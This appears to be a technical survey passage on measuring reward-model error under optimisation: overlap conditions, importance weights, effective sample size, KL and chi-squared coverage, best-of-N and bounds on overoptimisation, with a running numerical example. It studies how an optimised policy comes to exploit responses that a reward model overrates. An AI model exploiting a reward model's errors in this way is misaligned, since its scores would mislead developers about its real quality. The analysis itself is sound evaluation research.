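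A KL penalty during training doesn't necessarily keep the policy within the support of the labelled data. If the training software computes the penalty from the full softmax, a token with a base probability of 0.001 adds at most 6.9 nats, even if truncation prevented the labelling run from ever producing it. Drawing the labelled responses without truncation restores support, although very unlikely responses will still be missing from most samples.

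Support alone is also too weak to guarantee a useful estimate. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, examine a stronger condition called strict overlap. They study comparisons between people who did and did not receive a treatment, but the condition carries over to policies. Mix equal numbers of responses from μ and π, and let q be the probability that a given response came from μ:

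q(x, y) = μ(y | x) / [μ(y | x) + π(y | x)].

Support requires q to be above zero for everything that π produces. Strict overlap requires q to be at least some fixed η, which is equivalent to capping every importance weight at (1 − η)/η. Studies of average treatment effects also require q to be at most 1 − η because they estimate outcomes for both groups, but evaluating one target policy needs only the lower limit. In the original running example, q is about 0.002 for C, so support holds but strict overlap with η = 0.01 fails. Without strict overlap, no well-behaved estimator is guaranteed, for every possible pattern of outcomes, to halve its error when the data quadruple.

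Long outputs make strict overlap hard to satisfy. The KL divergence of π from μ is the average log weight, so it can't exceed the log of the largest weight. With η = 0.01, the largest weight is 99 and the divergence is at most 4.6 nats, however long the responses are. A response's divergence is the sum of its tokens' contributions, so the two policies can differ by an average of only 0.023 nats per token for 200-token responses, and 0.0023 for 2,000-token responses. D'Amour and colleagues prove more generally that, for a fixed η, the average new information each variable gives about group membership must shrink to zero as variables accumulate.

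They also show that the two-sided condition prevents any classifier from telling the groups apart with accuracy above 1 − η. A similar argument gives a test for large weights. If a classifier flags 90% of the target policy's responses and only 0.1% of the labelling policy's, the flagged responses have an average weight of 900. The classifier could simply search for a phrase if the optimised policy has learned to open most answers with it and the base policy rarely uses it.

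Length is not a problem if the groups differ only through a short summary of the variables, because overlap in that summary is then sufficient, as D'Amour and colleagues note. In theory, a policy that exactly maximises a KL-penalised score meets this condition, because its weights depend only on the prompt and the score. Actual training only approximates that optimum, and any side effects on style or wording make the groups differ in other dimensions too.

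### Smoothness in place of support

If similar responses have similar quality, labels on nearby responses limit how good or bad an unlabelled one can be. The usual formal version is a Lipschitz condition, under which the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. The reward of an unsupported response can then differ from that of any labelled response by at most L times the distance between them, and the analyst takes the tightest limits. Khan and colleagues prove that these limits are exact, because unsupported points never tighten each other's limits. They measure distance between contexts, such as users, and handle each action separately. For language models, the natural equivalent is a distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a prompt and response.

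Suppose C is at distance 1 from A and 3 from B, and A and B are 3 apart. With L = 0.2, A's reward of 0.6 limits C's reward to between 0.4 and 0.8, and B is too far away to narrow this further. The mean error would then lie between 0.1 and 0.3. This range is less than half as wide as before, but it excludes the true value of 0.45. The labels don't show that L = 0.2 is too small, because the rewards of A and B differ by only 0.3 over a distance of 3, which is consistent with any L of 0.1 or more. C's actual reward requires L to be at least 0.5. With L = 0.5, the mean error could be anywhere from 0 to 0.45, so the smoothness assumption rules out very little.

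Khan and colleagues note that the data can only provide a lower limit for L. They advise against choosing one value and suggest asking how smooth the outcome would have to be to justify a decision. They tested the method on an hour of logs from Yahoo's front page, after removing data to simulate a policy that withheld some articles from some users. Between 4.3% and 16.8% of the cases then lacked overlap. With L = 1, their ranges were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than those based only on the limits of the outcome. A fitted model that extrapolated into the gap overestimated the click rate.

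In a test on biological classification data, the assumption failed visibly at L = 1, because the function fitted to the labelled region was too steep once the sample was large. With L between 3 and 5, the ranges contained the true value in 97% to 98% of simulated samples of 10,000. But at L = 5, knowing the value for one case places no limits on the value for another that differs by as little as 0.2 on a single variable.

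The two datasets had only five and eight variables. Khan and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of any estimate of these limits shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d+2)), where n is the number of labels and d is the number of variables. Halving the typical error takes at least 2^(d+2) times as many labels, which is 128 times as many for five variables and more than anyone could collect for an embedding with thousands of variables. Most points in such an embedding are also far apart, so the limits would be loose even if they were estimated perfectly.

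### Linear rewards and coverage of features

A stronger assumption gives a single answer. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, r*(x, y) = θ* · φ(x, y). For a language model, φ could be the internal representation just before the final layer. A label on one response then gives information about every response that shares its features. If C's features were the average of A's and B's, its true reward would have to be 0.45, even though nobody had labelled it. If C had a feature that neither A nor B has, the labels on A and B would not determine its reward.

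The support condition therefore applies to directions in feature space instead of individual responses. Let Σ be the average of Δφ Δφᵀ over the labelled comparisons, where Δφ is the difference between the two responses' features. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted weights θ̂ satisfy

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ))/n),

where d is the number of features and C depends on the size of the rewards. They add a small correction if Σ has no inverse. This norm counts a mistake in θ̂ only to the extent that the labelled comparisons vary in its direction. The error in π's predicted reward, relative to a reference point v in feature space, is then at most

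‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ · ‖Σ^(−1/2)(E_π[φ] − v)‖.

The second factor is modest when π moves along directions in which the labelled pairs often differ, and it grows without limit as those differences disappear. Comparisons measure only differences in reward, so the reward needs a reference point. A common feature vector from the labelled data is a sensible choice.

If responses share no features, the labelled data determine the difference in reward between two responses only if a chain of comparisons links them. For example, comparisons of A with B and of B with C determine the difference between A and C, even if nobody compared those two directly.

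Zhu and colleagues also construct a problem with four actions in which picking the action with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, for every sample size n above one. A pessimistic rule, which subtracts a margin for uncertainty before choosing, has a loss that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Pessimism steers the policy away from responses that are poorly covered by the data, but it doesn't show how good those responses are. They see the usual penalty for moving away from the original policy as a rough version of the same idea.

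All this depends on having the right features. In the running example, C's true reward is 0.1, so if its features were the average of A's and B's, the linear assumption would be false, and it would be impossible to detect this from labels on A and B. Zhu and colleagues also hold the features fixed, whereas developers usually keep training them along with the reward model.

Even a correct linear assumption may not help when a policy acts over many steps. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, study how to estimate a policy's total reward over H steps from logged single steps. They assume that, for every policy, the expected future reward from each state and action is linear in d known features, and that the data cover those features as evenly as possible. Any method still needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples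 to reach a fixed accuracy. In the example they construct, each step has a state that never appears in the data and whose value is √(d/2) times that of the states that do. An estimation error at the last step therefore grows by that factor at every step back to the start. With eight features and ten steps, the error grows 1,024-fold, and any method needs on the order of a million samples.

The result doesn't apply to the one-step case of a single prompt and response, where ordinary least squares works under the same assumptions. The result also doesn't rule out estimating a reward model's error for an agent that the developer can run. The hard case depends on never observing the target policy's states. Its expected future rewards are linear in the features, but its immediate rewards are not. If the immediate true reward is linear, the developer can run the agent and apply the one-step method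 to each state it visits.

### Overlap in underlying qualities

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, argue that requiring overlap between exact texts is unrealistic, and replace that requirement with two weaker conditions. First, a limited set of underlying qualities, such as truthfulness and tone, must determine people's preferences. Second, the labelled data must contain every combination of those qualities. Labels on older responses can then be used to judge a new response with the same combination. Preferences need not depend linearly on the qualities, but somebody has to identify the right qualities or learn them from data.

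They tested the second condition on UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores responses for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score. They then built four training sets of 15,000 pairs each. The correlation between the two responses' difference in truthfulness and their difference in instruction following ranged from 0 to 0.9 across the sets. The reward models received only the text and which response was preferred. One test set had the same correlation as the training data, and the other contained only pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

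| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on similar pairs hardly changed, so an ordinary held-out test would have missed most of the problem. Conflicting pairs were harder even with uncorrelated training data, probably because their true rewards tend to be closer together, so poor overlap explains only part of the gap between the columns. The fall from 64.5% to 57.8% within the last column is a better measure of its effect. A model learns from conflicting pairs how much each quality matters, and if score differences follow a normal distribution, the share of such pairs falls from 50% at zero correlation to 14% at 0.9. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63. Every training set still contained some conflicting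 pairs, so the experiment covers only thin overlap.

A second experiment did remove the overlap completely. In its dataset, some annotators judged helpfulness on ordinary requests and others judged harmlessness on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The researchers tested whether reward models could predict each kind of judgement on the other kind of prompt, with synthetic labels as the standard. When the training data contained no such mismatched examples, a basic model was right on 54.9% of them, and a model with a component that discouraged it from relying on the type of prompt was right on 53.5%. On matched examples, they scored 64.1% and 68.4%. When one training example in ten was mismatched, accuracy on mismatched examples rose to 55.9% for the basic model and 58.9% for the modified one, and with an even mix it reached 60.0% and 63.7%. The modified model therefore did better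 on mismatched examples only when the training data included some.

Another way to weaken the requirement is to look for overlap in a coarser or earlier description of the situation. In *DOLCE*, Tamano (2025) considers systems that see the same people repeatedly. A clinic's rules may forbid a treatment for a patient's current condition, although other patients with the same earlier records did receive it. Tamano's method computes weights from the earlier records and combines them with a reward model. The estimate is unbiased if the model's error does not depend on the current condition, given the earlier records and the action. For a chatbot that always refused certain prompts during labelling, a comparable assumption would be that the reward model misjudges compliance equally on the prompts the chatbot refused and those it answered. This is hard to believe when the chatbot refused those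 prompts because they differed from the others. The method also assumes a finite list of actions, so it doesn't transfer directly to free-form text.

### Changing the policy or filling in the reward

A developer who can still change the policy doesn't have to estimate its performance where the data has no support. Sachdeva and colleagues compared three responses to missing support: forbidding unsupported actions, limiting how often a policy may choose them, and filling in their rewards with either the lowest possible value or a regression model's prediction. They trained policies on image-classification and credit-card data, and created gaps in support by setting every logged probability below 0.01 to zero, much as truncated sampling does.

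| Response | Effect in the running example if C lacks support | Result in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid unsupported actions | The policy always gives A | Poor |
| Fill in the lowest reward | C counts as 0, so the mean error is taken as 0.5 | Usually better than forbidding |
| Fill in a predicted reward | The result depends on the prediction for C | Good with an accurate model |
| Limit unsupported actions | C stays below a chosen probability | Good on both datasets |

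Forbidding C would work well in the running example, since always giving A has a true performance of 0.6 instead of 0.35. But in the tests, this approach probably removed many of the best actions. It also requires the system to consult the old policy each time it acts, and after several rounds of training it may have to consult a series of old policies.

The doubly robust method, which fills the gap with a regression model's predictions, performed as well as the limit on unsupported actions when the model was good. When the researchers gave the regression model fewer input variables, every method that relied on it did worse, while the limit was unaffected. Sachdeva and colleagues therefore recommend the limit, particularly where the model may be wrong. Some of the limit's advantage may come instead from its training objective, which corrects a known tendency of plain reweighting to overfit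 the logged probabilities.

They enforce the limit through the average importance weight, and their guarantee weakens rapidly as the smallest supported probability falls. That probability was 0.01 in the tests, but a long response has a far smaller one. For language models, it is more practical to count the zero-probability responses in a fresh sample. If the developer keeps the share of these responses below 5%, and the true reward and scores both lie between 0 and 1, unsupported responses can shift the mean error by at most 0.05. This kind of limit does not restrict C in the original running example, because the base policy produces C once in a thousand draws.

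## How many labels does a given amount of optimisation demand?

If the labelled data has support for everything the policy does, reweighting converges to the right answer as labels accumulate, though it may do so very slowly. The number of labels needed depends on how far optimisation has moved the policy, and two common measures of that distance can give very different numbers.

### Effective sample size

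The effective sample size of n weighted labels is the number of labels on the target policy's own responses that would give the same precision. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, reconstruct the derivation of the usual formula. The large-sample variance of the self-normalised estimate is

(1/n) · E_π[w (e − ē)²], where ē = E_π[e].

If large weights are no more likely than small ones to go with unusual errors, the average splits into E_π[w] times the variance of e under π. Labels drawn from π itself would have a variance of Var_π(e)/n, so

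effective sample size ≈ n / E_π[w] = n / E_μ[w²].

The denominator is the coverage coefficient, the mean squared importance weight under the labelled distribution. It equals one plus the chi-squared divergence, which is the variance of the weights.

In the running example, the optimised policy gives A (weight 0.714) and C (weight 500) equally often, so the coverage coefficient is about 250. Each label is worth 0.4% of a fresh one, so 10,000 of them are worth 40 fresh ones. The approximation is exact here because the errors of 0 and 0.9 are equally far from their mean of 0.45.

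The formula does not account for where the reward model's errors are. Elvira and colleagues warn that the same weighted sample can estimate one quantity well and another very badly. Suppose the reward model were wrong by 0.9 on A instead of C. The coverage coefficient would still be 250, but plain reweighting of 10,000 old labels would be as precise as about 23,000 fresh ones, because the base policy gives A more often than the optimised policy does.

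### The exponential of the KL divergence

A few very large weights can make the variance huge even when a typical estimate is accurate. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, therefore study the average absolute error instead. They find that reweighting needs about exp(KL) samples, where KL is the average of log w over the target policy's responses.

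To see why, suppose nearly all the target policy's responses have a log-weight close to KL. The labelling policy produces each of these responses about exp(KL) times less often than the target policy does, so they make up about exp(−KL) of the labelling policy's output. A sample much smaller than exp(KL) will probably contain none of them, while a much larger one will contain many, all with similar weights.

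The theorem covers both cases. With n = exp(KL + t) labels, the expected absolute error of the plain estimate is at most

√(E_π[e²]) · [exp(−t/4) + 2 √P_π(log w > KL + t/2)].

With n = exp(KL − t) labels, the average weight will probably fall short of its correct value of one. The probability that it reaches 1 − δ is at most

exp(−t/2) + P_π(log w ≤ KL − t/2)/(1 − δ).

These bounds are informative only if the log-weight usually stays close to its mean. Sums of many small independent terms meet this condition best, because the mean grows in proportion to the number of terms, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. Chatterjee and Diaconis use coin tosses as an example. Reweighting sequences of 100 fair tosses to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time gives a KL of 8.2, so exp(KL) is about 3,700. The coverage coefficient is 1.16¹⁰⁰, or about 2.8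 million. However, the log-weight has a standard deviation of 3.9, which corresponds to a factor of about 50 in either direction, so even here 3,700 is only a rough guide.

The condition fails in the running example because the log-weight is either −0.3 or 6.2, never close to its mean. That mean is the KL, ½ log 0.714 + ½ log 500 = 2.94, so exp(KL) is 19, but 19 labels have only a 2% chance of including a C. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, prove a condition that doesn't rely on the mean. The average weight converges to one if and only if the weight of a response drawn from the target policy, divided by n, tends to zero. Half of the optimised policy's responses have a weight of 500, so n must be many times 500.

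Chatterjee and Diaconis also have a version of their result for estimating how often the target policy gives a particular kind of response, to within a small percentage of the true figure. This version uses the KL between the labelling policy and the target policy restricted to that kind of response. Restricted to C, the optimised policy always gives C, so the KL is log(1/0.001) = 6.9 and the requirement is about 1,000 labels. This is the relevant figure for the running example, because the mean error there is 0.9 times the frequency of C. But a developer can calculate it only if they know which responses the reward model misjudges, and the KL of the whole policy doesn't show that this many labels are needed.

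### Normally distributed log-weights

The two requirements are easy to compare when log w follows a normal distribution with variance σ². The weights must average one under the labelling policy, which forces log w to have a mean of −σ²/2 there. Reweighting to the target policy shifts the mean up by σ² and leaves the variance unchanged, so

KL = E_π[log w] = σ²/2.

The mean of the exponential of a normal variable is exp(mean + variance/2), so the coverage coefficient is

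E_π[w] = exp(σ²/2 + σ²/2) = exp(σ²) = exp(2·KL).

The chi-squared requirement is therefore the square of the KL requirement.

| KL (nats) | exp(KL) | exp(2·KL) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 55 |
| 5 | 148 | 22,000 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 485 million |

*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) helps to show when each figure applies. With fewer than roughly exp(KL) samples, reweighting has at least an even chance of misestimating either the average weight or the average log-weight. With fewer samples than roughly the chi-squared divergence, it has at least an even chance of misestimating either the average weight or the target policy's mean weight, E_π[w]. This last mean is much harder to estimate than the average log-weight because it grows with the weights themselves. The chi-squared requirement is therefore the safer guide if the reward model's errors are largest on the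 responses that optimisation has made much more common. If the errors are bounded and unrelated to the weights, a developer may need fewer labels.

The coverage coefficient is never smaller than exp(KL), but it need not be much larger. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) compared the two as criteria for sample size in simulations of rare events in systems with little random noise. As the noise shrank, the required sample sizes grew at the same rate under both criteria and differed only in their constants.

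### Best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling has an exact answer. Let u be the share of the base policy's responses to a prompt that score below y, and assume that no two responses have the same score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that best-of-N returns y with probability

[u + μ(y | x)]^N − u^N.

The first term is the probability that all N draws score no higher than y, and the second is the probability that they all score lower. When every individual response is very unlikely, the difference is close to N u^(N−1) μ(y | x), so the weight is

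w = N u^(N−1).

The weight never exceeds N, and it approaches N only for responses near the top of the ranking. For a random response from the base policy, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average weight is therefore ∫ N u^(N−1) du = 1, as it should be, and the coverage coefficient is

∫ N² u^(2N−2) du = N²/(2N − 1).

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives the matching bound on the chi-squared divergence, (N − 1)²/(2N − 1), which is smaller by one.

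At N = 64 the coefficient is 4,096/127, or 32.25, so 10,000 labelled responses are equivalent to about 310 labels on the best-of-64 system's own outputs. If the labels are comparisons and both responses have to represent the new system, the weights multiply. This squares the coefficient to about 1,040, so 10,000 labelled pairs are equivalent to about 10 pairs from that system.

| N | KL (nats) | exp(KL) | Coverage coefficient | 10,000 responses are worth | 10,000 pairs are worth |
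|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 4,375 | 1,914 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 1,211 | 147 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 24 | 32 | 310 | 10 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 95 | 128 | 78 | 0.6 |

The KL column uses the standard formula log N − (N − 1)/N. For large N, exp(KL) approaches N/e and the coverage coefficient approaches N/2, so the two requirements stay close together. Normally distributed log-weights with the same KL as best-of-64 would have a coverage coefficient of about 570 instead of 32, because the weights would not be capped.

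These figures don't depend on response length or reward model quality. A developer can estimate u without log-probabilities by ranking a response's score among those of many fresh responses from the base policy.

Repeated responses make the true shift smaller than the formula gives. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs. The KL can't exceed log 2 for any N, because selection can at most return the better output every time. They prove that the formula overstates the KL by at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. δ is usually tiny for long answers but may not be for one-word answers.

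The running example has only three responses, so the formula overstates the shift there too. Best-of-64 returns C whenever at least one of the 64 draws is C, which happens 6.2% of the time. The weight of C is 62 and the coverage coefficient is 5.1. The mean error is 0.056. For estimating it, 10,000 old labels are about as informative as 2,000 fresh ones, so a developer could measure this error fairly well from the old labels.

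### Drift over a long response

Reinforcement learning has no such cap. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that the KL from the initial policy rises steadily throughout training, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that training usually ends with far more KL than best-of-N. *VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that token-level changes compound, so the variance of the weights grows exponentially with sequence length.

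Suppose training moves the policy by an average of 0.02 nats per token. A 200-token response then has a KL of 4 nats, and exp(KL) is about 55. At 500 tokens the KL is 10 nats and exp(KL) is about 22,000. At 2,000 tokens the KL is 40 nats and exp(KL) is about 2 × 10¹⁷. Best-of-N would need an N of about 60,000 to reach a KL of 10 nats.

Even 22,000 labels are not enough for the 500-token case if the log-weights are normally distributed. Their standard deviation is then 4.5, so one standard deviation changes the required number by a factor of nearly 90. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest a way to estimate what a smaller sample can capture. The largest weight among n draws is roughly the level that responses from the labelling policy exceed once in n draws. A typical sample contains no responses with larger weights, so it represents only the target policy's responses with weights below that level.

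| Labels | Share of the target policy's responses represented |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 23% |
| 22,000 | 29% |
| 1 million | 61% |
| 100 million | 87% |

This calculation assumes that drift builds up from many small changes, but trained policies often change in a few places. *Rebellious Student* (2026) compared fine-tuned models with their base model on 30 difficult mathematics prompts and found that a model trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, stayed close to the base model at most token positions. In an extreme case, a policy might differ from the base policy only by always opening with a phrase that the base policy uses once in 22,000 responses. The KL is again 10, but every response from the new policy has the same weight, so the coverage coefficient is 22,000 instead of 485 million. A sample of 10,000 labelled responses from the base policy would have a 36% chance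 of including even one with the phrase.

A large KL also doesn't always mean that most responses have enormous weights. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang et al., 2025) compared models trained on a graph-reasoning task with the distribution that had generated their training data. The KL grew in proportion to sequence length, but the share of sequences whose weight exceeded a fixed threshold did not grow with length. This shows that the mean log-weight can be a poor summary of how the weights are distributed, though a comparison between a model and its training data doesn't establish how a policy drifts under optimisation.

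Training systems that learn from slightly outdated responses face the same problem on a smaller scale. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Stable Asynchrony* that the effective sample size could collapse when the responses came from a policy only ten updates old. To limit this, *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) raises each weight to a power α between 0 and 1, choosing the largest α that keeps the effective sample size above a target. After normalisation, the new weights are exactly right for a policy between the old one and the new one. In the 500-token case with normal log-weights, α = 0.5 would lower the coverage coefficient from 485 million to 148, so 10,000 labels would give an effective sample size of about 67. But the estimate would then describe a policy with a KL of only 2.5, and the reward model's error on the policy the developer means to deploy could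 be much larger.

### When the measured effective sample size misleads

Developers usually calculate the effective sample size from the weights of the labelled responses themselves:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

This figure always lies between 1 and n, so, as Elvira and colleagues point out, it can't show that an estimator has infinite variance. It can also be badly wrong when the variance is finite. In the running example, the probability that 500 labels include no C is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 0.61. Such a sample has about 350 As, each with a weight of 0.714, and about 150 Bs with a weight of zero. Its estimated error is zero, which is useless, but its measured effective sample size is about 350, or 70% of the sample, because the As all have equal weights. The true effective sample size is 0.4% of the sample, or two labels. A single C in the sample would have lowered the measured figure to 2.2, so the figure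 is highest when the sample contains no C and the estimate is useless.

Other diagnostics based on the same sample have the same weakness. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, for any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will probably look acceptable, however different the two distributions are. The sample size in their proof is astronomically large, so the theorem matters mainly in principle, but in their coin-toss simulations the estimated standard deviation stayed misleadingly small in samples of up to a million. They propose instead averaging the largest weight's share of the total over many simulated samples and comparing that average with a threshold such as 0.01. A single sample of 500 without a C would pass, with a share of 0.003, but the average over many samples would be about 0.24 because some of them contain a C. They also construct a case much like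 the running example in which even the average misses the problem, because the one heavily weighted outcome is too rare to appear in most simulations.

Estimating the KL from the normalised weights doesn't solve the problem. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) shows that this estimate exceeds the true KL by less than log 2 on average, but can never exceed log n, where n is the number of labels. With 10,000 labels it can't be higher than 9.2 nats, even if the true KL is 50. In the sample without a C, the estimate would be 0.36 nats, while the true value is 2.94.

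Even a very large sample can underestimate the divergence between two distributions. Sanz-Alonso used 100 million simulated draws to estimate the chi-squared divergence between two normal distributions whose means were 3.5 standard deviations apart, and concluded that reweighting would need about 10,000 samples. The exact divergence is exp(3.5²) − 1, which raises the requirement to about 173,000. Most of that value comes from draws about seven standard deviations from the mean, and a sample of 100 million almost never includes one that far out.

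The average weight does reveal the gap in the running example. If the sample contains no C, the average is about 0.5 instead of 1, and the sampling noise from the As and Bs is only about 0.015, too small to explain the shortfall. If the sample contains one C, the average rises to 1.5.

The check is less useful when the missing share is small or the observed weights vary widely. If the optimised policy gave C 2% of the time and A otherwise, a sample without a C would have an average weight of 0.98, with a standard error of about 0.03, and the developer would overlook a mean error of 0.018. If the weights in a sample of 500 have a standard deviation of 3, the standard error of their average is 0.13, and the sample could miss a quarter of the target policy's responses without clear evidence. Small systematic errors in the log-probabilities can also shift the average for long responses. Self-normalised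 weights average one by construction, so the check works only on the original weights.

As with missing support, a better check is to draw fresh responses from the target policy and compute their weights, which requires no labels. In the running example, ten draws from the optimised policy have a 99.9% chance of including a C. The developer can then calculate the share of responses with a weight of at least n, the number of labels. Chen and colleagues call this share the coverage profile and prove that it is at most KL/log(n/e).

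| Case | Labels | Share of the target policy's responses with a weight of at least n |
|---|---|---|
| Running example | 500 | 50% |
| 10-nat drift, normal log-weights | 10,000 | 57% |
| Best-of-64 | 10,000 | 0 |

In the running example, Chen and colleagues' bound is 56%, close to the true 50%. A few hundred draws are enough to estimate a share like this to within a few percentage points, however extreme the weights are, but they could badly underestimate the mean weight. But even if none of 300 draws has a weight of n or more, up to about 1% of the policy's responses could still have one, at 95% confidence. An error of 0.9 on those responses would add 0.009 to the mean error, ten times the reward model's mean error under the base policy.

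## How large can the error be, given the error on labelled data?

When a few very large weights make reweighting unreliable, a developer may settle for an upper bound on the mean error instead of an estimate. The standard bound combines the size of the reward model's error on the labelled distribution with the policy's distance from that distribution. It requires no assumption about which responses the reward model misjudges.

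### The coverage bound

The derivation starts from the reweighting identity, E_π[e] = E_μ[w e]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean of a product can't exceed the product of the two factors' root-mean-squares, so

|E_π[e]| ≤ √E_μ[w²] · √E_μ[e²].

The first factor is the square root of the coverage coefficient, which is 15.82 in the running example. The second is the root-mean-square error on the labelled distribution, which is 0.02846. The bound is therefore 0.4503, and the true mean error is 0.45.

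The bound is exact when each response's error is proportional to its weight. The weights of A, B and C are 0.714, 0 and 500, so proportional errors would be 0.0013, 0 and 0.9. The actual errors are 0, 0 and 0.9, which is almost the worst possible pattern.

The bound can be far too high when errors are spread out. If the reward model overrated every response by 0.02846, the mean error would be 0.02846 under any policy, but the bound would still be 0.45. If the error of 0.9 were on A instead of C, the bound would be 11.9, which is useless on a scale from 0 to 1.

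A variant of the bound limits the change in mean error between the two policies. If both face the same prompts, the weights average one on each prompt, so subtracting a constant from all the errors on a prompt leaves E_μ[(w − 1)e] unchanged. Subtracting the base policy's mean error on each prompt gives

|E_π[e] − E_μ[e]| ≤ √(C − 1) · s,

where C is the coverage coefficient and s is the root-mean-square deviation of the errors from their prompt's mean. In the running example this gives 0.4492, and the true change is 0.4491. If every response has the same error, the limit is zero, which is correct. This version also suits comparison data, because it does not depend on the constant that comparisons leave undetermined.

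The table shows the original bound for a reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on labelled data. The last column gives the error on labelled data that would guarantee a mean error of at most 0.05.

| Optimisation | Root of coverage coefficient | Bound on mean error | Labelled error needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.033 |
| Best-of-16 | 2.9 | 0.29 | 0.017 |
| Best-of-64 | 5.7 | 0.57 | 0.0088 |
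| Best-of-256 | 11.3 | 1.13 | 0.0044 |
| 5-nat drift, normal log-weights | 148 | 14.8 | 0.00034 |

If scores and true rewards both lie between 0 and 1, the last two bounds carry no information.

### Separating prompts from policies

Tang and colleagues prove this bound for RLHF. They also show that the square root of the overall coverage coefficient is at most the product of a prompt factor and a policy factor. The prompt factor is the root-mean-square ratio of each prompt's frequency in use to its frequency in the labelling pool. The policy factor is the square root of the coverage coefficient for responses, at the prompt where that coefficient is largest.

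Suppose 90% of the labelling pool is about coding and 10% about medicine, but users ask about each equally often. The prompt factor is √(0.25/0.9 + 0.25/0.1) = 1.67. With best-of-64, the policy factor is 5.68, so the product is 9.5. Labelling more medical prompts would reduce the prompt factor, and optimising less would reduce the policy factor.

The split can be much looser than the original bound because its policy factor is taken at the worst prompt. If a policy matched the base policy on 99% of prompts and behaved as in the running example on the other 1%, the square root of the overall coefficient would be 1.9, but the policy factor would still be 15.8.

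Tang and colleagues use the bound as one term in a larger bound on the gap between the objective a developer measures on a finite sample and the true objective. The larger bound also has a term for sampling error and one for the common practice of clipping extreme log-ratios in the KL penalty. With 10,000 prompts, one response to each and no KL penalty, the sampling term is 0.03 at 95% confidence. It rises to 0.044 if the developer uses the same prompts to choose among 100 checkpoints. More prompts would shrink the sampling term but not the reward error term, which is 0.45 in the running example.

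### A limit on every algorithm

A developer might hope to avoid the loss by using the reward model more cleverly. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that, in the worst case, this can help only up to a point. They measure loss against a comparator, which is any policy with high true reward, and define it as the comparator's expected true reward minus the algorithm's. Let ε be the root-mean-square error under the base policy, and C a limit on the comparator's coverage coefficient. For any algorithm and any achievable C of at least 16, there is a case in which the loss is at least

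¼ √(C ε²).

The proof takes a reward model that gives every response the same score. The algorithm must choose a policy π̂ without learning anything from the scores. The proof then picks a true reward that differs from the score in proportion to (π* − π̂)/μ, where π* is the comparator, and scales the difference to have a root-mean-square of ε. This makes the true reward higher wherever the comparator is more likely than π̂ to respond, and the loss is

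ε √(Σ (π* − π̂)²/μ).

The proof compares π̂ with the base policy if π̂ has moved far from it, and with a policy that has moved if π̂ has stayed close. In both cases π̂ does worse than the comparator, because the algorithm can't determine from identical scores whether moving is better than staying close.

With a coverage coefficient of 100 and an ε of 0.05, the loss is at least 0.125. The construction does not keep the true reward within fixed limits, so it is a weaker guide when the reward scale is bounded. C in this result is the comparator's coverage coefficient, whereas the coverage bound uses the coefficient of the policy whose error the developer wants to limit.

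### Best-of-N and the choice of N

The two coefficients come together in a decomposition. The loss relative to a comparator is

E_π*[r* − r̂] + (E_π*[r̂] − E_π̂[r̂]) + E_π̂[r̂ − r*].

The coverage bound limits the first and last terms. The middle term is small if the algorithm finds responses that score about as well as the comparator's. For best-of-N no weight exceeds N, so the coverage coefficient is at most N and the last term is at most √(N ε²). With rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues prove that the loss is at most a constant times

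C log(1/ε)/N + √(N ε²),

once N is large enough relative to C. The first term reflects the chance that N draws contain nothing as good as the comparator's responses, and it falls as N grows. The second term rises with N because a larger sample is more likely to include a response that the reward model badly overrates.

The running example has both effects. The "exact coverage" column uses the actual coefficient for three responses.

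| N | True reward | Mean error | Bound, exact coverage | Bound, √(N ε²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.510 | 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 6 | 0.597 | 0.005 | 0.034 | 0.070 |
| 64 | 0.569 | 0.056 | 0.064 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.284 | 0.569 | 0.569 | 0.90 |

True reward peaks at N = 6, when best-of-N has almost eliminated B and seldom finds C.

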